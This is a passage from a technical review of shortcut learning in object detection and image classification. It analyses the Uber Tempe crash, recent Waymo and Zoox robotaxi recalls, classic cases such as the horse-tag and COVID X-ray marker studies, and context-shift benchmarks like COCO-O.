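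The software detected something at the woman's position when she was about 107 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. In object-detection terms, this was both a missed pedestrian and a false positive for another class.

### The classifier and the design rules

The rules that the software used to predict an object's path from its label were also part of the problem. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new.

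These rules explain the right-hand column of the table. The woman was walking across the lanes the whole time. At 4.2 seconds the label changed to "vehicle", and because the software had no earlier positions to use, it predicted that the object would stay where it was. By 3.9 seconds the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to predict movement, but along the lane. The software made the same two predictions for "bicycle", at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds.

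The NTSB emphasized the loss of tracking history, and Uber later changed the software to keep it. But the timeline suggests that another rule was also faulty. The software labeled the woman a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and after the first 0.1 seconds of that period it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It had some tracking history by then, but the assumption that bicycles follow lanes apparently overrode it. A longer history might have changed the prediction, since her successive positions led towards the car's lane.

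The software had different rules for pedestrians. It did not assume a destination for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing elsewhere. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's measured speed and direction, as long as it kept labelling the person a pedestrian. Either a correct and steady label or better rules alone might therefore have been enough to predict the crossing.

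The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, because Uber was worried about hard braking for false alarms. By then the software could not prevent a crash within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and began slowing gradually instead of braking hard. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking for automated driving. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

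### Whether the missing crosswalk affected the label

In its final report, NTSB wrote that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not consider jaywalkers. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, has a nearly identical sentence. Read literally, the explanation means that the software would have recognised the same woman on a crosswalk, so it seems to describe a detector that depends on an object's surroundings.

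The mechanism described in both reports doesn't support that reading. The software chose a label first, then used the crosswalk rule to predict where a pedestrian would go. A rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks would also be pointless if the software could not label anyone there a pedestrian. Elsewhere in the final report, the NTSB attributes the wrong label to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The sentence about crosswalks probably conflates two failures, a wrong label and a missing rule.

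A learned correlation could still have contributed to the wrong label. Most things in the middle of a traffic lane are vehicles, and a classifier that had learned this would lean towards "vehicle". The bicycle beside the woman may have pushed the label towards "bicycle". Alternatively, the combination of a walking person and a bicycle seen from the side may have been too rare in training for the classifier to handle, which could also explain why the label kept changing. Obstruction is the only one of the five possible links between a concept and an error that there is clear evidence against. NTSB's investigators found an unobstructed line of sight from the moment of first detection, and the bicycle didn't hide the woman because she was pushing it on the side away from the car.

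Choosing between the remaining explanations would require knowing what the classifier was trained on and whether its input included crosswalks or lane markings. Neither of the NTSB's accounts of the software covers this.

It is also unclear how much the crash reveals about image-based detectors. Every label in the timeline came from radar or lidar. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. NTSB's analysis lists the cameras among the sensors that detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its timeline lists only radar for that detection.

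Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, the newer software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of 88 metres, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Since the scene was the same, the difference must come from the software. But the NTSB notes that the new version included the changes to path prediction and braking "as well as other changes", so it is unclear which change corrected the label. Running the old software on an altered scene would have been a better test for shortcuts. If it had steadily labelled the woman a pedestrian once the bicycle was removed from the data, the bicycle would have been a cause of the failure.

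### The Williston crash

In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot drove into the side of a truck's trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot could steer and adjust speed but needed constant supervision. Tesla said soon afterwards that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky.

If that is right, the failure was mainly due to low contrast between a white trailer and a bright background. But a system that mostly follows other vehicles from behind also rarely sees a trailer side-on across a fast road. Unfamiliarity with that view, or reliance on the usual view of a vehicle, would fit the facts as well as low contrast does. The NTSB determined that the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, but this finding is about the driver and doesn't help to decide among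 these explanations.

### Waymo and freeway construction zones

The 2026 recalls involve cars with nobody behind the wheel, so investigators can't attribute these failures to an inattentive driver. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis, all of its fifth-generation vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account.

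Waymo described two groups of events. On 11 and 19 April, a total of six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between cones that marked a closure in the adjacent lane.

In the notice, Waymo named both a perception fault and a planning fault. It wrote that its cars might enter construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. For Phoenix, it stated that the cars did not recognise the ramp signs, which points to perception. For the Bay Area, it repeated the "and/or", so some of those seven cars may have detected the zone and driven in anyway, while others may not have detected it. Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank in July, as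 it had in the original version that NHTSA received on 17 June.

The car's own records could probably show whether the fault lay in planning or perception. It lay in planning if the records show that the car had detected a construction zone when it drove in, and in perception if they show no such detection. Only a perception failure would make it sensible to ask about a learned correlation. The training data may have consisted mostly of open freeway, so that the system learned to treat ordinary lane markings and moving traffic as evidence that a lane was open. Alternatively, the signs may have been too small or distant to read, or cones in that arrangement may have been new to the system.

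CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May. Slade remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up. His account suggests that a person in the car had enough information to recognise the zone, but it doesn't show whether the software recognised it.

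Other recall notices separate perception from planning much better, so the form's format doesn't explain the vagueness about construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, so the detection worked but the response was wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the robotaxi company Zoox stated that a stationary or very slow car might move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it, which is a failure of perception.

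According to NHTSA, Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. All cars capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June. Even if the problem had disappeared, nobody outside the company could have told which of the three changes had solved it, so the update provides no further evidence about the cause.

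*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, after the June update, Waymo had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo's second recall for closed lanes covered 4,488 cars, including some with a newer, sixth-generation system. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents. They show that the June update was not sufficient, but it could have fallen short in how the cars recognize closed lanes, how they set priorities, or both.

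Waymo was more specific about another recall that it filed at the same time. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo's own explanation includes the obstruction, but the car's memory may matter as well, because a system that remembered the officer's last signal would depend less on an unbroken view.

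### Zoox and heavy smoke

Of these cases, the Zoox recall comes closest to an object appearing without the things that usually accompany it. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke and not yet cordoned off with cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while steering away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers 105 vehicles, Zoox described the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes.

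Cones usually mark a closed road, so a system could learn to depend on these companion objects and fail to recognise a closure without them. The smoke also obstructed part of the scene. Heavy smoke on a road is rare, so the software may have had few examples to learn from. These three explanations could each account for what happened on 20 June, and more than one could be correct.

The firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes only after the Zoox car had reversed. If another Zoox had then approached through the same smoke and stopped early, that would have been some evidence that the cones mattered. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, so there is no second case for comparison.

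Zoox investigated the root cause between 22 June and 8 July and discussed it with the regulator, but left the form's space for the cause blank, as Waymo had. Its wording is also ambiguous in a similar way, since software that may not "detect and respond" could fail at either step. The car's late braking suggests that it eventually detected something, but that could have been the smoke, a fire engine or a person. Zoox released new software on 15 July and took measures to keep its cars away from active fires. If there are no further events, those measures could be the reason, even if the new software is no better at detecting smoke.

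### Counting only the failures

Recall notices and crash reports describe occasions when something went wrong. Waymo's June notice lists 13 events but not how many construction zones its cars handled correctly. The failure rate would be 1% if the cars encountered 1,300 zones and 0.01% if they encountered 130,000.

Without that number, it is also impossible to tell whether any feature of the scene is associated with failure. In seven of the 13 events, the cars drove between cones. Suppose for simplicity that the six events in Phoenix involved no such cones. The failure rate with cones divided by the rate without them is then

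rate ratio = (7 / 6) × (share of all zones without such cones / share with them)

The same 13 events give different ratios depending on how common that arrangement of cones is. If half of all construction zones have it, the ratio is 1.2, and the cones make almost no difference. If a tenth have it, the ratio is 10.5, and the cones appear dangerous. If nine tenths have it, the ratio is 0.13, and the cones appear protective.

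Even 13 may overstate the number of independent events. The events happened on only three dates, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Several cars may have made the same mistake at the same site, in which case the reports describe only a handful of scenes. Anything unusual about one of those sites, such as a badly placed sign, would appear in several events and look like a pattern.

Overall safety is a separate matter. Rivers cites Waymo's own calculation that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

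The Tempe investigation has the same gap, though data that could have filled it probably existed. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. Uber's recordings may well have included many people crossing away from crosswalks, some of them with bicycles. Checking how often the software labelled these people correctly would have been a first test of whether the location or the bicycle mattered. NTSB's report contains no such figures.

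### Missing records and missing comparisons

The Tempe case is unusual because a timeline of the system's labels and predicted paths was published. For the Waymo and Zoox events, only the companies' summaries are available. Even the Tempe timeline gives only the label the software assigned at each moment, not the scores of the other labels. A small influence from the surroundings could have decided the label if "pedestrian" had scored just below "bicycle" throughout, but removing one cue would probably have changed little if "pedestrian" had scored close to zero.

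Even complete records would cover only the scene that occurred. To establish that the bicycle caused the wrong label, investigators would also need to know what the software would have output had the woman been walking without one. Some tests after the Tempe crash recreated the scene for other purposes. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed and found that the car would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it could not reveal an error in perception.

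Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the crossing on a closed course, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The test was meant to find out whether the car would brake, and it used Volvo's perception system, not Uber's. Researchers could look for a shortcut in Uber's software by running it on a similar course with the dummy alone, with the dummy and the bicycle, and with both on a painted crosswalk. Staging each version is slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers more often edit the scene in an image.

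## Known shortcuts in image recognition and how each was established

Researchers have tested shortcuts in image recognition far more directly than those in driving systems, because editing a photograph is much easier than restaging a road crossing. Most of the well-known cases involve classifiers, and of the six below, only the camera-trap study also tested a detector.

The evidence for these shortcuts varies a lot in strength, and the table lists it from weakest to strongest. If a model does worse at a new site, something about the images matters, but it could be almost anything. A gap between subgroups, such as patients with and without a chest drain, points to a particular cue, although the subgroups may differ in other ways. A heat map estimates how much each pixel contributed to an output, which gives a location but not the property the model used there. The most direct test is to remove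 or insert the cue and run the model again.

| Case | Models tested | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera locations | Classifiers and detectors | Worse performance at new sites |
| Collapsed lungs and chest drains | Classifiers | Gap between subgroups |
| Pneumonia and hospital marks | Classifiers | Changes to the correlation in the training data |
| Horses and a photographer's tag | Classifiers | Removal and insertion of the tag in single images |
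| COVID-19 and X-ray markers | Classifiers | Exchange of markers between images, with random patches as a control |
| Moles and surgical ink | Classifier | Photographs of the same 130 moles with and without ink |

### The tank and husky stories

Two famous examples are missing from the table. In the usual version of the first, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, but the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had only learned to recognise the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects decades of retellings that contradict each other. In some, the network used the angle of the shadows or a difference in film processing, and in others it had to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The essay traces none of them to a primary source. It suggests that the story grew out of a speculative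 question Edward Fredkin asked at an AI conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks*, another search for the story's origin, quotes a text from 1992 that already calls it a "legend".

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, to test whether explanations help people spot a bad classifier. They picked 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier's output was "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Before seeing explanations, more than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and slightly under half mentioned snow. Afterwards, almost all of them identified the snow as the cue. Because the researchers planted the cue, the experiment provides no evidence about how often classifiers pick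 up such a cue by accident, though people often retell it as if it did.

### Animals at new camera locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. The background hardly changes between pictures, which makes them useful for testing whether recognition depends on place. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained models on images from ten locations, then tested them on images taken at those locations on other days and on images from nine new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets.

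| Measure | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier error, whole images | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classifier error, images cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Detector AP × 100, single images | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Detector AP × 100, most confident detection in each burst of images | 84.8 | 84.1 |

Cropping removed most of the background and cut the classifier's gap from 22 percentage points to 11. This is consistent with the classifier relying on background, but cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes the whole task easier. The remaining gap probably has other sources, such as lighting, camera type and angle of view. A shortage of images per location is unlikely to explain it, because accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of each location's training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

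The detector, a Faster R-CNN, did better than the classifiers, losing 7 points of AP on single images and less than 1 point when it could use the clearest image in a burst. Beery and colleagues found that many of its failures involved animals that were small, badly lit, blurred, camouflaged or partly hidden. The boat calculation would predict this, since familiar surroundings help most when the object is faint. But a detector that has learned what a place looks like when empty would also pick out a faint animal there more easily, even without linking any species to any background. The drop in AP may also understate how many more animals the detector misses at a fixed threshold.

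The study is best known for its pictures of cows, which are illustrations and not part of the experiment. A commercial tagging service gave "cow" a score of 0.99 for a photograph of a cow in a pasture, but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for two photographs of cows by the sea. The cows' size and pose also vary across the three photographs, along with the scenery. The service labels whole images, so its results don't show where a detector would draw boxes.

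Beery, Morris and Yang later built on the difference between detectors and classifiers in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019). They noted that the accuracy of species classifiers can collapse in a new region because of new backgrounds and new species. They proposed using one general animal detector everywhere and training only the species classifier on local images.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

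A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier that learned to detect pneumothorax from the tube would do worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who looked through its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. The team then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a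 higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

Precision also differed, at 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without, but part of that gap could be because there were four times as many cases with drains. If the classifier recognised both groups equally well and both calculations used the same false alarms, a precision of 0.90 for the larger group would imply about 0.69 for the smaller one. AUC does not depend on the size of the groups, so it is better evidence here.

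The gap in AUC doesn't prove that the classifier used the drain, because large collapses are both easier to see and more likely to need one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the labels to be more accurate for cases with drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, across datasets, classifiers gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This makes those explanations less likely. A larger collapse, for example, can't raise the score of a patient who has none. Patients with drains may still look different in other ways, so the decisive test would be to remove the drain from the image.

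Comparing images with and without drains would also be fairer if the lung collapses were of similar size. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) does something similar for demographic groups, comparing them using the same mix of findings and labels for each. It reports that good average accuracy can hide failure on whole diagnoses.

### Pneumonia and hospital marks

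Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained classifiers on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A classifier trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

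The difference between the two hospitals inflated the first figure. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined figure can be higher than both because it also includes comparisons between images from different hospitals, where recognising the hospital is often enough to rank the images correctly. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the others. If a rule scored images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai higher, it would correctly order 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of pairs of one pneumonia image and one other image, and tie on another 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for such a rule.

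They also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two hospitals. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. But when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so the network could probably have identified the hospital even with the token covered.

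None of this shows that the pneumonia classifier used the patient's hospital to make its predictions. To test that, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
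| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The stronger the link between hospital and disease, the better the classifier did on images from the same hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The experiment that planted a colour bias in trucks showed the same pattern. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gains at the original hospitals are large and appear in both directions. The hospital experiment is good evidence that the correlation caused the inflated performance. It doesn't identify which marks the classifier used, and there may have been no single one, since the hospital can be identified from many regions of the image.

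Pooling data from two hospitals can improve a classifier's score at a new site, even if it still scores lower there than at the original hospitals. The classifier trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, while those trained on only one scored 0.725 and 0.756.

### Horses and the photographer's tag

PASCAL VOC is a collection of photographs that researchers long used to compare recognition systems. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright tag near the bottom left corner. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of its competition nor the participants noticed the tags for many years.

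Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on this collection. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep network. Their average precision on horses was almost identical, at 80.5% and 81.6%, but the deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector map highlighted the corner with the tag.

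The researchers then edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it output "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the deep network. These edits establish that adding or removing the tag could change the Fisher-vector classifier's output, but they were made to individual pictures and don't show what share of its correct answers depended on the tag. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have had other cues. The heat maps suggest that the hurdles at horse shows were one of them.

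The Fisher-vector classifier also used water to recognise boats. Its heat maps highlighted water at the bottom of almost every boat image, and boats that hid the water counted as evidence against "boat". It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while the deep network still used the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* predicts that classifiers like this would fail on a sailing boat on a trailer. The shipwreck supports that prediction, but it is a single picture, and a wreck looks unusual for a boat even at sea, so the missing water may not fully explain the error.

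Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the deep network depended less on context because it had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. It still used shortcuts, partly recognising aeroplanes by the plain blue strips created when software padded the photographs to a square. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. It also used relatively more context for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together.

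Deep networks can pick up the tag too. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes one trained to separate the PASCAL VOC horses from ordinary ImageNet pictures. The network's heat maps highlighted the tag, as well as bars and fences. Heat maps are weaker evidence than image edits, but these make it unlikely that the problem was limited to Fisher vectors.

### COVID-19 and X-ray markers

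Early in the pandemic, many teams reported classifiers that recognised COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Several had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. This accidentally created the same kind of spurious correlation that the Waterbirds training set has by design, but without any counterexamples.

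DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the approach by training a network on 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The network did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. A difference in labelling is unlikely to explain the drop, because the original network still had the problem when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

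Heat maps, which suggested what the network was using, often highlighted the markers for the left and right sides of the body, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image.

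Pasting anything into an X-ray can change a network's score, so they repeated the exchange with 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging from their p-values, four of these patches raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by as much as the marker did. This control makes the evidence stronger than that from the horse edits, even though the figures come from a single pair of images. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised its score more than nearly all random patches did.

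They also explain why tests at new hospitals can miss shortcuts. Networks were able to recognise a patient's sex in images from both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still do well at the new site. Comparing performance between hospitals therefore can't identify a shortcut or rule one out.

Researchers can look for such cues before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether specific image properties alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can find only cues that somebody thinks to test. A year into the pandemic, a review found few if any models fit for clinical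 use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

### Moles and surgical ink

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how the ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 melanomas, before and after applying the ink. They also cropped images to remove the markings.

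| Images | Benign moles wrongly flagged | Melanomas found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

Of the six cases, this one has the best evidence that a cue causes errors. The mole is the same in both photographs, the ink is real, so there are no editing artefacts, and there are enough images to estimate an error rate. The ink raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike, so AUC fell only slightly, but false alarms more than tripled at the device's fixed threshold.

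Cropping is a less clean test of the ink's effect. The cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than the photographs that never had ink, so cropping must have helped in some other way too, perhaps by removing surrounding skin or making the mole larger in the image.

The experiment does not show why the ink raised the scores. Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training images carried ink more often than benign moles did, which would make the ink a learned shortcut. But if few of the classifier's more than 120,000 training images contained ink, the markings may instead have raised the scores because they were unfamiliar. If green ink raised the scores just as much in a repeat of the test, a learned link between violet ink and melanoma would be a less likely explanation. The advice to keep ink out of the pictures is sound in either case.

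### SpuriVerse and vision-language models

Each of these cases concerns only a few cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected more than a hundred cues by working back from a vision-language model's errors. Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. They train on such large and varied data that nobody can list all the correlations in it.

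GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. When asked which of these errors might come from a spurious correlation, it proposed 1,717, of which human reviewers accepted 194. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is visible.

For each of the 194 suspected correlations, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the suspected cue and one without it. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched. Yang and colleagues kept a cue if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more, which left 124 correlations. Of these, 33.1% were object co-occurrences, such as ski poles leading a model to answer that a person on foot is skiing. In another 37.1%, the most eye-catching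 thing in the picture drew the answer away from the object in question.

This check is better than a reviewer's judgement, but it has two weaknesses. The pictures with and without the cue were made separately, so they can also differ in layout, lighting and anything else the descriptions leave open. The samples are also small. With ten pictures on each side, a gap of 30 points is only three pictures. If a cue had no effect and a model answered each picture correctly half of the time, the model would still show a gap at least that large in 13% of cases, and at least one of three independent models would do so in about a third of cases. Since 64% of the candidates passed, chance can't explain most of the 124, but it could explain some of them.

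Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models on the 124 original photographs. The best scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. Scores on ordinary questions from the same sources ranged from 64% to 85%. Scores could fall below chance because the selection favoured photographs likely to lead models to a wrong answer. Warning the models about spurious features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score from 16% to 42%.

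Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, had a much larger effect. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on photographs with correlations absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Photographs with unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original photographs with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
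| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue, and that it does worse on ordinary questions because it had relied on shortcuts to answer them. This is plausible and matches the trade-off in the boat calculation. But the model could instead have learned to avoid whichever answer the picture most strongly suggests, since that answer is wrong in every generated picture used for fine-tuning. This would help with new misleading cues and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually correct. Testing the fine-tuned model on the matching pictures without the cue would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that had only learned to avoid the obvious answer should do worse on those.

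## Natural images compared in usual and unusual surroundings

Most of the experiments described so far used edited or generated images, which leaves some doubt about whether models make the same errors on ordinary photographs. In a simpler design, researchers sort unedited photographs by how typical the surroundings are, or by where the photographs were taken, and compare a detector's scores across the groups. Any drop in score found this way could also occur in practice.

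The weakness of this design is that photographs with unusual surroundings differ from others in more than their surroundings. A cow in the same picture as a clock is probably in a town, where it may be further from the camera and partly hidden by a car.

### Comparisons by style and by place

Early benchmarks changed many things at once. For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 web images of COCO's 80 object classes in six forms: bad weather, paintings, cartoons, handmade objects such as toys and origami, tattoos and sketches. They chose these forms because each removes more of an object's detail than the last. A Faster R-CNN detector with an AP of 37.4 on COCO (all AP figures here are multiplied by 100) averaged 16.4 on the new images, scoring 25.1 in bad weather and 9.8 on sketches.

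This is mainly a change in appearance, so it doesn't test whether a detector depends on the other objects that usually appear with an object. Even in the weather images, which are closest to COCO's photographs, snow covers some objects and fog dims others.

Better detectors tend to score higher on both sets of images. To correct for this, Mao and colleagues fitted a line through the scores of 11 older detectors and defined

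effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

For Faster R-CNN this is 16.4 − 0.45 × 37.4, or about −0.4, so it did about as well as its COCO score predicts. Most older detectors also scored close to zero. Models pretrained on much larger image collections did far better, though Mao and colleagues warned that their training data might have included similar pictures.

COCO-O is no longer difficult for the best detectors. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a detector built on a pretrained network of 7 billion parameters scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, an effective robustness of 36.8. The warning about training data applies to this result too. The slightly higher score on COCO-O suggests that the two sets differ in difficulty as well as style, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure exactly how much the shift lowers performance.

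Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *COUNTS*, tested both detectors and multimodal language models under distribution shift. When the task was to locate objects from a description, GPT-4o was 56.7% accurate and Gemini 1.5 was 28.0% accurate, though both models are now old. *ODOV Benchmark the Open Domain Open Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) combines changes of setting with new object classes, because the two often occur together in real scenes. *VFM4SDG* (2026) finds that a change of setting mostly makes detectors miss objects and less often makes them confuse classes.

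The camera-trap study made a geographic comparison on a small scale, with a similar mix of species at familiar and new locations. A comparison between countries would be harder to interpret because the objects vary as well as their surroundings. If a detector misses more stoves in one country than in another, the cause could be unfamiliar kitchens or unfamiliar stoves.

### Sorting photographs by an object's companions

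Gairola and colleagues narrowed the comparison to which objects appear together. They took each COCO class in turn as the target and ranked the other classes by NPMI, a measure of how strongly they co-occur with it. They labeled the top fifth of this ranking typical and the bottom fifth atypical. They put a photograph in the typical set if it showed the target with at least one typical class and no atypical ones, and in the atypical set if it showed the target with at least one atypical class and no typical ones.

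COCO's 5,000 validation photographs yielded 3,501 for the typical set and 389 for the atypical set. To keep the comparison fair, Gairola and colleagues reduced the typical set to 465 photographs, so that each target had roughly as many typical photographs as atypical ones. Sixteen of the 80 classes had no atypical photographs, and 28 of the other 64 had fewer than three.

All the detectors did worse on the atypical set. Co-DINO, a transformer-based detector, scored 9.5 AP points lower when it used a small network (ResNet-50) to compute its features, and 5.4 points lower with a larger one (Swin-L). Grounding DINO, which accepts class names as free text, scored 6.3 points lower. An image classifier and two vision-language models scored 8.6 to 11.0 points lower, but on different metrics, so their gaps aren't directly comparable with the detectors'.

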